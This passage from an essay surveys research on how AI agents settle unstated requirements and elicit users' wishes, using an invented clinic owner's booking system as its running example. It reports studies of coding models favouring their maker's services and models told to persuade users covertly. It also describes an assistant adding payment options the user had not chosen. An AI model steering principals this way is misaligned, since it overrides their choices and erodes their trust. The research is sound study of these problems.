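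When writing single pieces of code, six of the ten models favoured their own side by a statistically significant margin, which was as large as 18.8 percentage points. The margin reached 39.2 points when models worked as agents and built a ten-file project. The preference also spread from earlier files to later ones. In the strongest case, once the first file used a service from the model's own side, about 90% of later files did too, even though their tasks were unrelated to the first file's.

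In a task that involved passing messages between programs, every model wrote code for Google's service except Amazon's models, which wrote code for Amazon's. This shows both a habit shared across companies, since even OpenAI's models chose Google, and a commercial preference for a developer's own products. *The Invisible Hand* (2025) also found that models concentrate heavily on a few providers, with a median Gini index of 0.80. The index is 0 when every provider gets an equal share and close to 1 when a single provider gets nearly everything.

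A model may lean towards its maker's products without anyone having decided to promote them. For example, the company may have trained it on more of its own documentation and example code than its rivals did. Catal and colleagues measured the choices but not their cause.

### Does it matter where the defaults come from?

Most of the evidence points to habits that models picked up from the code they were trained on. Zhu and colleagues' agents were told to follow existing conventions, so their switching doesn't show that they lacked a preference. But neither a considered preference nor obedience explains why the file an example is in matters so much. Fable's tendency to write its own code looks more like a general preference, because it appears in many unrelated categories. Still, Fable often explains this choice by referring to the situation, such as a project that has no database yet.

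These programming studies do not show that all of the models' defaults are shallow. None of them covered choices like how long to keep a patient's notes or what a parent may read. Defaults on those questions might reflect something closer to values, and they might differ more between models than defaults for ID numbers do.

A default can come from habit, a value judgement or commercial bias. The source doesn't change the owner's loss, but it does affect which remedies would work.

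A written rule seems to overcome an agent's habits fairly reliably. When Zhu and colleagues stated which option to use and said it took priority over the existing code, two agents produced working code with that option in 59 of 60 runs. When the agents were shown an example but not told the rule, they did so in 38 of 60. In four real open-source projects, adding a rule to the file of standing instructions that the agent reads at the start raised successes from 0 to 117 of 120. An owner who knew to write such a rule could therefore probably get the notes encrypted with one sentence.

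She could ask a second agent, built on a rival company's model, to review the work. This should help against a commercial bias, because the rival's model has no obvious reason to share it. It may do little against a habit that all the leading models share, since the second agent could also consider a booking system without backup tests normal. Shared habits would also leave many clinics with the same weakness at once, even if they used different agents.

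If an agent did consistently prefer convenience to privacy, a rule about encryption would correct only that one choice. The preference would still shape every other decision the owner didn't know she was leaving to the agent.

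## Can the AI work out what the principal would have wanted?

A human assistant who thinks people fuss too much about privacy will still lock the clinic's filing cabinet, because the owner would obviously want it locked. An AI could set aside its own preferences in the same way. The privacy-minded and convenience-minded agents each settled the open questions by their own priorities. A well-aligned agent would instead use its best estimate of what the owner wants, so the result would depend on how well it understands her.

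In 2018 Christiano defined an aligned AI as one that is trying to do what its operator wants it to do. The definition covers motive but not knowledge or skill, so an aligned AI can misread an instruction or fail to see that a side effect would be unwelcome. An assistant who buys apples for someone who prefers oranges is still aligned if the assistant believed the person wanted apples. An aligned AI also has to judge whether to ask the operator a question, based on how much the answer matters to the operator, how confident the AI is in its own guess and how annoying the interruption would be.

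Such an agent picks the booking system it expects the owner to value most, so she loses something only if it misjudges her. In the worked example, each of the four open choices adds or subtracts its own points, so the agent needs to know only whether she would want each thing, not how much. It could think encryption was worth 5 points to her and the access limits 60, and still build the 90-point system. If it had a 10% chance of getting each choice wrong, she would lose 10 points on average, compared with 40 and 60 with the two agents that followed their own priorities.

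### What she says now and what she would say on reflection

If the agent asked the owner whether she wanted monthly backup tests, she might say no, because they sound like an extra expense. Christiano distinguishes preferences like this, which a person would state if asked now, from preferences on reflection, which she would hold after thinking it over under ideal conditions. He usually uses "preferences" to mean the second kind. He points out that a user often can't tell whether she is in control of an AI, so her wish to stay in control has to refer to what she would count as control if she understood the situation.

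Christiano also expects a useful AI to serve short-term preferences. One reader worried that this would mean handing out sweets, since people like the taste and refuse them only for their health. Christiano replied that these preferences are about what happens soon, but people rank the near future partly by what it leads to. An agent that serves the owner's short-term preferences can therefore consider a leak six years from now when it sets up her system this week.

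Philosophers have long used the same idea to define what is good for a person. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) discusses the version Peter Railton proposed in 1986. Railton held that a person's good is "what he would want himself to want" if he looked at his present situation with full and vivid information and made no errors of reasoning.

The repetition of "want" matters because what a fully informed person would want for herself can differ from what she would want for her uninformed self. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, an essay by crazy88 and a co-author, gives the example of someone who would benefit from looking up the times of a film. A fully informed version of that person already knows the times and doesn't want to look them up, so the theory has to consider what the informed self would advise the uninformed one to do. The clinic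 owner's encryption key raises the same issue. If she understood encryption perfectly, she might be happy to hold the only key herself, but she would not recommend this to the real owner, who keeps her password on a sticky note.

### Mistakes about means

Shemmer borrows an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which someone is about to drink a glass of petrol, thinking it is gin. The informed self wants the drinker to put the glass down. The drinker would accept this advice on hearing the reason, because they already want to stay alive.

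One reader, replying to crazy88, explains how an AI could reach the same advice. The AI first builds a model that predicts the person's decisions. It then separates what the person wants from what they believe, replaces their beliefs with its own better ones, and runs the decision again. The model predicts that the person will drink given their original beliefs, but not given the AI's. The reader admits that separating wants from beliefs is the hard part, because an accurate model of how anyone decides would be very messy.

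Many of the owner's omissions are like the glass of petrol, in that they come from a false belief. She already wants the notes to stay private, but she leaves out encryption because she assumes that every booking system keeps notes safe. If she learned otherwise, she would ask for it. She also wants to be able to treat patients next year, so she wants backups that load. Current models can identify privacy as a requirement for clinic records, and even the older models in *What Prompts Don't Say* often met requirements that nobody had stated. For gaps like these, the objection is right that the agent can work out what the owner's concern for her patients requires without sharing that concern.

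Inference can also help with rules she follows but can't put into words. An agent that saw which notes she let students read on their last ten placements could probably predict her decision on the eleventh better than she could explain it.

The AI can even handle some ordinary tradeoffs. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues criticise the idea of aligning AI with preferences in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), but accept that it can work for narrow decisions such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are used to weighing cost against quality or time against comfort. The owner has bought enough equipment to show roughly what she will pay for speed or reliability, and the AI could use those purchases to choose her hosting plan.

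### Two thousand old files

The owner currently has no preference about how long to keep old notes, so the agent cannot estimate one. It can only predict what she would come to want if someone explained the choice.

An AI may still be able to guess what the principal would have wanted. In another of Shemmer's examples, a person has tasted only chocolate ice cream, and their informed self, who has also tried vanilla, recommends vanilla. Shemmer argues that the informed self can't justify this advice, because nothing connects vanilla to what the person already wants. That may be a good objection to a theory of well-being, but an AI doesn't need such a theory to choose a flavor for someone. As crazy88 and the co-author point out, a method for finding out what people value can be useful without being perfect. If nearly everyone with this person's tastes likes vanilla, it's a good guess that this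 person will like it too.

The guess is good because it hardly matters how the person comes to try vanilla, but the way someone explains the choice about the old notes could matter a lot. Suppose the clinic has files on 2,000 people who last came more than eight years ago. About 20 of them return each year, and the chance of a leak in any year is 1%.

One adviser tells the owner that about 20 of these patients come back every year, some with the same injury, and that without their notes she would have to start again with each. The adviser adds that a leak would be serious, but that there is a 99% chance of no leak in any given year. The owner decides to keep the files.

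Another adviser tells her that 99% of these patients don't come back in a given year, though the few who do would miss their notes. The adviser adds that the chance of a leak over ten years is nearly 10%, and that a leak would expose what 2,000 people told her in confidence. She decides to delete the files.

Both advisers used the same figures, mentioned both risks and said nothing false. Better arithmetic would not settle the matter either. Deleting the files leaves 20 returning patients a year without their history, and keeping them exposes an average of 20 patients a year (1% of 2,000). The owner would still have to decide whether it is worse for a patient to lose their history or to have it leak, and she had no view on that to begin with.

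The owner is invented, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list framing effects like hers among the well-documented ways people depart from the standard model of rational choice. They also argue that people construct preferences from their values and reasons, often while deciding. An agent could predict the owner's reaction to each adviser perfectly and still not know what she "would want if informed", because that would depend on who informed her. Even if she heard both advisers, the order in which they spoke could affect what she wanted.

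### Would full information help?

In theory, a fully informed owner has heard every explanation, so nobody has to choose one for her. In 1995, the philosopher Connie Rosati raised two objections to ideals of this kind, both summarised in a review by Norlin (1995).

Rosati's first objection is that a person may not care what her fully informed self wants. Norlin compares this person to someone who hates chocolate and has no reason to order a chocolate dessert just because an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of herself wants her to. Similarly, the fully informed version of an owner, having vividly imagined 2,000 separate leaks, might become so anxious that the real owner would dismiss her advice.

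The second objection is that a fully informed self may be impossible. To compare a life of close attention to other people with a life of cheerful insensitivity to them, that self would need to appreciate each from the inside, and each takes a different sort of person. Someone who could be both would have no settled personality on which to base a preference. Norlin replies that more modest theories avoid this problem, for example those in which "informed" means only that a person knows everything she is capable of knowing.

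A modest standard would suit the owner well, because she doesn't need to live several lives to decide about old files. Half an hour of explanation would probably be enough to inform her. But someone would have to decide what to explain in that time, which brings back the problem of the two advisers.

An AI could instead simulate many informed owners and let them vote. crazy88 and the co-author discuss a model like this, in which versions of a person who developed along different paths form a parliament. It answers the philosopher David Sobel's objection that a person's informed selves at different times will give conflicting advice. But the essay also says that someone may have to select the members carefully. Suppose ten simulated owners each hear a different fair explanation, and seven vote to keep the files and three to delete them. If the AI then adds five more who hear about the leak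 first and vote to delete, deletion wins eight to seven. The AI's choice of members would have decided the outcome, even though it told no lies and did not consult its own wishes about privacy.

A reader commenting on *Against utilitarianism*, a forum post by Gwern, quotes a comparison by the philosopher David Enoch. Charging a watch's batteries makes sense because the time is independent of the watch, and a charged watch tracks it better. If the time were whatever the watch showed, there would be no reason to charge it. Enoch meant this as a challenge to theories that say a person's informed responses make something valuable, but it also helps sort the clinic's gaps. Whether an encryption method protects the notes doesn't depend on what the owner thinks, so informing her brings her closer to the right answer. With the old files, nobody has identified an answer that her informed opinion would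 track.

In another comment on the same post, a reader suggests that if some informed selves recommend one life and others another, the two may be incomparable. Incomparable options aren't necessarily equally good, so the agent can't assume that picking either policy is harmless. If the two policies were equally good for the owner, a £5 saving on storage would settle the choice, and she would probably find that absurd. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a good assistant in this position doesn't pretend to know which option is better, and helps the person make an informed choice. In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that an idealised self can provide a privileged standard of what someone should value. People can be wrong about how to get what they already value, but beyond that, they have to decide how much authority to give to a hypothetical version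 of themselves.

### Is there an intention to follow?

In 2025 a critic in an online discussion among alignment researchers argued that aligning an AI with people's intentions may not make sense, because neither individuals nor institutions have a single coherent intention. Every instruction in ordinary language is ambiguous, so the AI has to use its own judgement or ask. If it asks, the answer contains new ambiguities, so at some point the AI has to stop asking and act. Instructions also conflict, as when someone wants a short summary that leaves out nothing important.

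The critic concluded that an AI able to handle all this well would be doing something close to "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal for an AI to act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. The critic thought anything less would eventually fail in some case nobody had foreseen.

Seth Herd, whose work the critic had cited, agreed that people don't have many long-term intentions, so an AI can't do much to follow them. But Herd was defending only an AI that follows a person's instructions as the person meant them at the time, which Herd considered coherent, though not free of problems. The critic answered that the same difficulty seems to arise in the short term. For example, if a disgruntled programmer takes over the channel that carries instructions, the AI still has to work out whose intentions count.

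Herd seems right that short-term intentions exist. The owner intends patients to book online, and an agent that built her a newsletter would have failed her. But she has no intention at all about the old files. Limiting alignment to present intentions makes it coherent by leaving out matters on which she has none, and the agent must still deal with those.

Herd has also argued that an AI that follows instructions does not need to understand them perfectly, because it can check what its user meant before it acts, and the user can correct it afterwards. This helps a user who would recognise the mistake, but it helps much less when she would accept either policy on old files until she heard the other adviser.

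### Acting on someone's values

Another dispute was about whether an AI that acts on someone's values ends up sharing them. One participant in an online discussion of Herd's proposal argued that people want an AI to do what they mean, which depends on their values. The participant reasoned that an AI that understood those values perfectly and reliably acted on them would be functionally the same as one that had them.

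A second participant replied that a person's values can be interpreted in more than one way, and that no policy satisfies every interpretation because some conflict. The first participant asked for examples, and wondered whether the interpretations might differ in how much initiative they give the AI. An AI with a lot of initiative that was asked to fetch coffee might reorganise the person's life so that they slept better and no longer wanted coffee. The second participant gave the example of someone who keeps trying to quit smoking and failing. This person may not really want to smoke, so that each cigarette is a mistake, or may want to smoke, so that trying to quit is the mistake.

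Serving someone's values also differs from sharing them when those values change. Herd thinks an AI's goal could be a kind of pointer to someone else's goals. Suppose the owner now cares most about privacy, but after a year of trying to treat returning patients without their notes, she comes to care more about continuity. An AI with a pointer to her goals would change with her, while one that had adopted her original values as its own would keep arguing for deletion. The pointer is clearly better for a principal who is still learning what she thinks.

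The AI still has to judge whether a change of mind reflects what the owner has learned or just a bad week. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that people's preferences also change through drift, deliberate choice or an oppressive environment, and that the new preferences are then no better informed than the old ones. An agent can set aside all its wishes about patient notes and still rely on its own standards for what counts as a fair explanation, a considered opinion or a mistake. Two agents equally devoted to the owner could differ on these standards and build her different systems.

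### Which gaps can the AI fill?

One way to sort the gaps is to ask whether the owner would reach the same answer whichever fair explanation of the matter she heard. If she would, the agent can infer her answer, even if she has never thought about the matter. If her answer would depend on the explanation, someone has to make a choice.

| Open question | What the agent has to go on | How to settle it |
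|---|---|---|
| Encrypt the notes? | She wants them private | Inference |
| Test the backups? | She wants to keep her records | Inference |
| May a student read this note? | Her past decisions | Inference in familiar cases |
| Which hosting plan? | How she usually weighs cost against quality | Inference |
| Delete old notes beyond the legal minimum period? | Two aims she has never weighed against each other | Choice |
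| May a parent read a sixteen-year-old's notes, where the law leaves it open? | Sympathy with both | Choice |

An agent could run a rough version of this test itself by predicting her reactions to several explanations and checking whether those reactions agree. The test wouldn't be neutral, because the agent would have to judge which explanations were fair. But it would catch cases where her answer depended on who spoke first, which a single confident prediction would hide.

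Some gaps that fail the test don't deserve the owner's attention. Her choice of blue for the buttons might depend on which shade she saw first, and the agent should just pick one. The old notes matter more, but whether she needs to decide about them now depends on whether the clinic has any. If it had none, the agent could leave the question open for years. But it already has 2,000 files, so leaving the question open means keeping them, and the 1% chance of a leak starts in the first year.

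## Can the AI help principals form and state their wishes?

When a request leaves something open, the AI can ask the principal a clarifying question. For the clinic owner's 2,000 old files, the agent might ask, "What retention policy would you like for inactive records?" She may not know what a retention policy is. Even if she does, she has no view yet, so she will probably answer "whatever is normal" and leave the choice to the agent.

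Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoverLLM*, describe a similar failure in writing. Someone asks an AI for a personal essay about a hard lesson, feels that the neutral, formal draft is wrong and suggests "maybe a unique tone?" The AI asks what kind of unique tone, and the person isn't sure. The next draft feels too emotional, and the revision seems too distant. Several turns later, the person realises that the essay should reveal something personal but stay restrained. These two bad drafts helped because the person could react to them without describing a good one.

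Kim and colleagues also told two small language models to help simulated users discover what they wanted. The instruction made a Llama model worse at this, because the model mainly asked questions that the users couldn't answer. A Qwen model offered concrete options instead and did better in creative writing. Agents rarely ask about a missing rule, but asking more questions probably wouldn't help a novice much on its own.

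### Questions, examples and explanations

Saracay and colleagues turn this idea into a model called COPREF, short for co-constructed preferences. F is the set of product features that could matter to a user, and Sₜ is the set of features on which the user has formed a view by turn t of the conversation. The first set, S₁, is small. The agent's messages can add features to it, and the user never forgets one, so

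S₁ ⊆ S₂ ⊆ … ⊆ F.

At the end, the user judges the agent's suggestions only by the features in the final set. Someone who has never thought about the width of hiking boots can't use width to choose between two pairs.

The requirements for adding a feature depend on which of three kinds it is. Here the kinds describe what someone needs in order to form a preference, although their names come from the economics of product quality, where they describe whether a buyer can check what they bought.

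| Kind of feature | What the user needs | Example from the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Search | A question | How much to spend on hosting |
| Experience | Examples to react to | How the calendar should look |
| Credence | An explanation | Who should hold the encryption key |

An example or an explanation can also bring out a preference the user already has, but in this model a question can never create one. One user may already have a preference about a feature when another does not. A physiotherapist who once lost a year of records, for example, would need only a question about backups.

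To test the model, Saracay and colleagues asked 25 people to imagine shopping for a sweater with an AI agent. For each of ten features, such as neckline, material and shoulder style, participants could state a preference, say they didn't care, or ask for examples or an explanation. Every participant asked for help at least once. They stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after reading an explanation.

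This is encouraging, but the study counted any typed answer as a preference, however vague. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the explanations, and the study didn't test whether a different explanation would have led people to a different preference. The study recruited participants by word of mouth. Most were young and used AI often, and none had to wear the sweater.

### Shopping with a simulated novice

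Saracay and colleagues used the model to build COSHOP, a benchmark covering clothes, films and books. Each of its 300 simulated users is based on a real customer and has one target item, which is the last thing that customer bought or rated highly. The agent can talk to the user for up to five turns, then searches a catalogue of more than 26,000 items and recommends five. The user picks one, and the agent succeeds only if that item is the target.

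Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the target 94.3% of the time when it received all of a user's preferences at the start, but 27.6% of the time when it had to learn them by talking to a novice. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 57.0% of cases when a question could bring out any preference, but in only 27.7% when some features required examples or explanations. None of the five models tested exceeded 56% in any of the three product areas.

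No model explained a technical feature without being asked, even though the instructions summarised the three kinds of feature. The models typically asked six to ten questions, and a fifth of GPT-5.2's questions only asked the user to confirm something they had already made clear. All the models showed examples, but tended to describe them using features the user had already mentioned. Replacing GPT-4.1-mini's descriptions with complete lists of features raised its success rate from 36% to 46%.

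Users also sometimes missed the target when the agent recommended it. In the clothing tests, GPT-5.2 recommended the target in 65% of cases, but users chose it in only 56%. In a rerun of the final choice, users who had complete product descriptions and knew all their preferences picked the target more often than the agents had ranked it first. Teaching principals can therefore help them review recommendations as well as make requests.

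The size of the drop probably wouldn't carry over to real shoppers. Saracay and colleagues treated a feature as a credence feature, one the user would need help with, if it was rare in the catalogue or in the customer's past purchases. By this method, a book's author was a credence feature for all 100 simulated readers, although few people need a technical explanation to have a favourite author. A real shopper would also be happy with many items other than the target.

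### A tree of small decisions

*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) addresses a problem much closer to the clinic owner's. It presents a system that helps people who can't program to specify a website before a coding agent builds it.

1. The user makes a short request, such as "I want to build a recipe-sharing platform".
2. The AI divides the project into a tree with five main branches: the product overview, core functions, non-functional requirements (such as security and speed), business rules and the design of the user experience. Each branch splits into smaller topics.
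3. The AI takes one topic at a time and asks closed questions, in which the user chooses between options or ranks them. The user can also answer "don't care" or "don't know".
4. The AI summarises the answers as a preference, adds it to those it has already collected and revises the rest of the tree to fit.
5. When no topics remain, the AI writes a detailed requirements document.

In one example, the AI asks how the site should check user reviews, and the user replies "Don't know, maybe don't care". The AI then asks an easier question about whether the site should be relaxed and open or use stricter measures to ensure safety.

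Zhou and colleagues tested the system on 37 projects based on real websites. An AI wrote a full requirements document for each site, which served as the hidden intention of a simulated user. The score was the share of the hidden requirements that appeared in the final document. The researchers compared the tree with a free-form conversation and with coding agents that asked no questions.

| Model | Coding agent, no conversation | Ordinary conversation | Tree of decisions |
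|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 (Codex) | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 (Claude Code) | 0.565 | 0.618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 (Gemini CLI) | 0.359 | 0.554 |

The tree did best with all three models. The paper's headline figure, a 54% improvement, compares it with ordinary conversation using Gemini. But with Gemini, ordinary conversation did worse than asking nothing. The tree's improvement over Gemini CLI is 19%, and with Claude, its improvement over Claude Code is under 4%.

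The overall figure for GPT-5 is also hard to reconcile with its scores on the five branches. The tree beat ordinary conversation by at most 0.128 on any branch, yet by 0.167 overall. A simple average of the five branches would put ordinary conversation at 0.569 instead of 0.503, and the tree would still score higher, but by less.

Claude Opus 4.5 then built websites from the documents. An AI judge found that the sites met 0.338 of the requirements when nobody had consulted the user and 0.656 when the tree was used to consult them. Human judges gave 0.453 and 0.520, about a fifth of the improvement the AI judge found. They scored only the sites that ran, so the two sets of scores may not cover the same sites. The AI judge was also the same model that had built the sites. It may have given credit for features in the code that a visitor couldn't find or use, though Zhou and colleagues don't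 explain the difference. The clinic owner would be in the human judges' position, so their scores are the better guide to what she would notice.

### Choosing "recommended"

Only one real non-expert tried the system, on ten projects. The documents came closer to the hidden requirements as the conversation went on, and the user said the system allowed detailed control. But in one transcript, even the closed questions were too hard. The project was a tool for monitoring how fast websites load, and the AI asked how to define "slow", offering options such as "time to first byte". The user replied, "Don't understand." The AI simplified its questions and recommended an answer to each. The user chose the recommended answer to two of the three.

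The user did well to admit to being lost, and the recommended settings may have been good. But the AI decided those two points itself, just as it would have done without asking. In another example, a user offered a choice of Alipay, Apple Pay and credit cards picked Alipay. The final document listed all three, plus WeChat Pay and, in some areas, payment on delivery, because the AI had added what it considered best practice.

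Zhou and colleagues also trained a smaller model to conduct these conversations, penalizing it each time a simulated user answered "don't care". This discourages pointless questions, but it could also teach the AI to skip important questions that seem unimportant to the user. If clinic owners tend to answer "don't care" when asked about backup tests, an AI trained on their answers might stop asking.

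The results show a faint sign of this. In one setup, training with the penalty raised the average score from 0.527 to 0.536, but scores fell in two branches, non-functional requirements (from 0.539 to 0.522) and business rules (from 0.524 to 0.496). In a second setup, using GPT-5, no branch got worse. The differences are small, and training had covered only the other branches, so this may be chance. Both falls disappeared when the training also rewarded the model according to an AI judge that knew the hidden requirements.

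### Trials with real people

The best evidence from real people concerns wishes they already have. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of a method called GATE (generative active task elicitation). The study gave 388 people five minutes each to convey their preferences on one of three subjects: which news articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or what a valid email address looks like. Some wrote a description, while others answered questions from GPT-4, which were open-ended, yes-or-no or about examples it had made up. In the news task, some labelled existing articles instead. Everyone then judged a set of test cases, and GPT-4 tried to predict their judgements from what they had conveyed.

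For articles and email addresses, open-ended questions led to better predictions than written descriptions did. For the stolen bread, the two did about equally well. Part of the advantage came from speed, because scores on the main measure were higher when learning was faster. After the full five minutes, the improvements were less often statistically significant. People generally found being interviewed no more demanding than writing, and sometimes less demanding.

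The study also shows that people judge their own descriptions poorly. Participants who had written about their reading tastes rated how well they had covered them at 5.3 out of 7 on average, then lowered this to 3.9 after seeing the test articles. Another participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com or co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". An AI that followed the written rule would have rejected that address.

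People's choices can reveal more about what they want than their descriptions do. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) found that as few as two of a person's choices predicted their preferences as well as a prompt they had written. Participants often misjudged which method worked better and picked the less accurate one.

The clinic owner could use this for her rule about who may read which notes, since she follows it but can't put it into words. The agent could give her cases to judge, such as whether a student may read the notes of a patient they aren't treating, or whether a colleague covering a holiday may open last year's notes. She could answer a dozen of these in a few minutes, and the agent could infer a rule and test it on further cases. This works because she already makes these decisions in her job.

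Kim and colleagues tried to help people whose wishes are less settled. They represent a user's wishes as a tree that runs from broad to specific. For example, someone who wants a poem about an animal may discover that they want it to be about a pet, and then specifically a cat. They trained small models with a reward for each wish that a simulated user discovered, minus a penalty for long replies. In creative writing, the share of discoverable wishes that were discovered rose from 39.0% with a Qwen model that had only received instructions to 45.2% with the best of the trained versions.

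They then asked 75 people to write a story, poem or essay with one of three versions of the Qwen model. Of those who used the trained model, 84% rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the original and 72% for the original plus instructions. If the groups were equal in size, the difference between 84% and 80% is one person. People tended to finish sooner with the trained model. Some said it "anticipated what I was thinking", while others found its options overwhelming or "a bit standardised".

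### The answer already exists

A novice who says that an AI anticipated their thoughts may be right, or the AI may have given them those thoughts. The benchmarks can't distinguish these cases because the simulated user's preferences are set before the conversation starts. In COSHOP, the user's preferred value for each feature is the target item's value. If the target is a blue wool sweater, the user wants blue and wool, and the conversation affects only whether the user finds this out. Zhou and colleagues' simulated users likewise start with a complete requirements document.

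This makes the tests possible to score, but it leaves out the hardest part of the real clinic owner's problem, which is that her answer depended on which of the two advisers she heard. A simulated owner whose target system deleted old notes would settle on deletion whichever adviser explained the choice.

In Kim and colleagues' simulation, an AI can only bring out wishes that the user is already disposed to have. They acknowledge that real users may have no initial direction and may construct their wishes entirely during the conversation, which gives the AI more influence. The reward gives the AI a point for each new wish, so if developers used it with real people, the AI could also earn points by talking them into wishes. Only 4 of the 75 conversations in the trial contained a real change of mind, but this doesn't show where the wishes came from, because someone who follows the AI's first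 suggestion throughout hasn't changed their mind either.

Simulated novices may also show more knowledge than real ones would. When Zhou and colleagues used GPT-5 and Claude to play the non-expert, the models failed to give the answers "don't know" or "don't care" when they should have. The researchers used DeepSeek-R1 instead. Its answers matched those of human annotators 67.7% of the time, while the annotators agreed with one another 72.2% of the time.

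A better test would give different people different explanations. Developers could recruit 200 clinic owners who have no view on whether to keep old patient notes, and have an AI explain the choice to them. For half the owners, the explanation would start with returning patients, and for the other half, with leaks. If about 70% of both groups kept the notes, the explanations would seem to be helping owners find a preference they already had. If 80% of one group and 30% of the other kept them, the explanation would be determining many owners' choices.

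A result in between would be harder to interpret. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), a paper on training models on people's choices, says that a person who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts may have a real but weak preference for A. An AI could reasonably act on a weak preference about the colour of a website. If the decision concerns 2,000 people's medical notes, the AI should probably tell the owner that she might have answered differently if she had heard the arguments in another order.

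### How much the AI's wording can change

The economic models of unawareness leave out how an expert's description of an option can sway people. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports experiments in which 2,012 people chose an e-book from a large catalogue, using either a search engine or one of five leading AI models. The researchers randomly picked a fifth of the books to promote, so people choosing at random would have taken a promoted book about 20% of the time.

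| How the shop promoted the books | Chose a promoted book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, promoted books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| AI, promoted books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| AI told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| AI told to persuade, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| AI told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score is the share of the books a person named as promoted that were actually promoted. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. Labelling the promoted books and warning people beforehand did not significantly reduce the effect.

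Much of the AI's persuasion seems to have come from underselling the other books. It gave promoted books longer descriptions and described the rest flatly or with caveats. The flat descriptions and caveats predicted people's choices better than praise for the promoted books did, though this is a correlation, because the models chose their own tactics in each conversation. An agent steering the clinic toward unencrypted notes likewise wouldn't have to praise them. It could describe encryption in one dull sentence and add, truthfully, that anyone who loses the key loses every note.

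People also stood by what the AI had steered them to. When offered a dollar instead of the book, people the AI had persuaded kept the book about as often as everyone else. After they learned what had happened, the share who kept it fell by only about 5 percentage points. An owner whom the agent had steered away from encryption might also defend the decision as her own. If the agent had said nothing, she would at least not believe she had considered and settled the matter.

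The result has limits, because the book was free, the stakes were low, and the models were instructed to sell, which an agent building a clinic's website normally wouldn't be. But models can also change a text's emphasis without such instructions. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) found that most of the models it tested changed the framing of product reviews or interviews in about 15% of their summaries, for instance by making a positive review sound neutral. One small model did so in about a third. These were older models, and newer ones may be more faithful.

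Explanations can sway people even when no one is trying to sell them anything. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people made a decision, saw an AI's suggestion and could then revise their choice. When the AI disagreed with them, they switched 42.9% of the time. The odds of switching were 4.9 times as high when a bar chart explained the suggestion as when there was no explanation, and 6.5 times as high when a written description gave the same information as the chart. It is often sensible to change your mind after hearing a reason, but it is less clear why the format of the reason should matter.

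Helping someone write down their wishes can change those wishes. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about social questions while an AI suggested biased ways to complete their sentences. Their attitudes moved towards the AI's position. An agent that finished the owner's sentences as she typed her request could shift her wishes in the same way, without presenting an argument she could examine.

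### Which options appear

The AI also influences the outcome by deciding which options to present. In *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins* (2025), people deciding between two options met AI-generated versions of their future selves. When the AI added a third option with a matching future self, 20.0% of participants chose it, compared with 2.7% of the control group. The addition may well have helped them, since they might never have thought of it, but some people would have chosen differently if the AI had suggested another option. Participants who met future selves for only their two original options were also more likely to change their decision than people who met none.

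*Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) finds that an assistant can include the best product and rank it correctly, yet still cause a harmful switch because of the alternative it shows beside that product. A reviewer would therefore need to know which alternative the owner saw and how it looked beside encryption, as well as whether the agent mentioned or recommended encryption.

Someone with unusual needs may never see the option that suits them. *The Basic B*** Effect* (2025) studied AI agents personalised to individual users and found that people who made unusual choices were generally no more likely to receive unusual options from their agents. An owner who would be happiest keeping notes on paper and only the bookings online might be offered three versions of a fully online system.

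In Zhou and colleagues' system, the AI draws the tree, writes the options, sometimes marks one as recommended, summarises the answers and writes the final document. If the tree has no branch for backups, the AI will not ask about them. The owner has more influence than she would with an agent that asked nothing, and the human judges' scores suggest this makes the result somewhat better, but the AI's ranking can still affect every step.

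How much this matters depends on the gap. Two AIs with different priorities would probably both lead the owner to choose encryption if they described it fairly, and they should arrive at much the same rule about students. With the old files, the agent's judgement still determines the result when it asks her, but through her answer instead of directly.

Plain wording should reduce the influence. An agent could describe each option at similar length, give the main drawback of each and leave out the "recommended" label when the choice depends on values. In Salvi and colleagues' experiments, putting the promoted books first had little effect when the AI used neutral descriptions, but it was showing the books' existing descriptions, not writing its own.

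## Who other than the AI could supply the missing requirements?

The clinic owner would leave out much the same things if she asked a human developer for a booking system. She tells her doctor and solicitor even less about how to do their work. Medicine and law have long served clients like her, and both have rules about what the expert may decide alone, what the client must decide, and what the expert must explain even if the client doesn't ask.

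### What professionals owe an uninformed client

US states base their rules of conduct for lawyers on the American Bar Association's model rules. Under Rule 1.2, clients set the objectives of a case, and lawyers must consult them about the means. Some decisions always belong to the client, such as whether to accept a settlement or, in a criminal case, how to plead. Rule 1.4 requires lawyers to explain enough for the client to make informed decisions.

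Under the official commentary, clients are expected to defer to lawyers on technical and tactical matters, and lawyers to defer to clients on expense and possible harm to other people. By that standard, an agent should choose the clinic's encryption method itself but ask the owner about the 2,000 old files, because a leak would mainly hurt her patients. The rules don't specify who decides when lawyer and client disagree about means. If they can't resolve the disagreement, the lawyer may withdraw or the client may find another lawyer.

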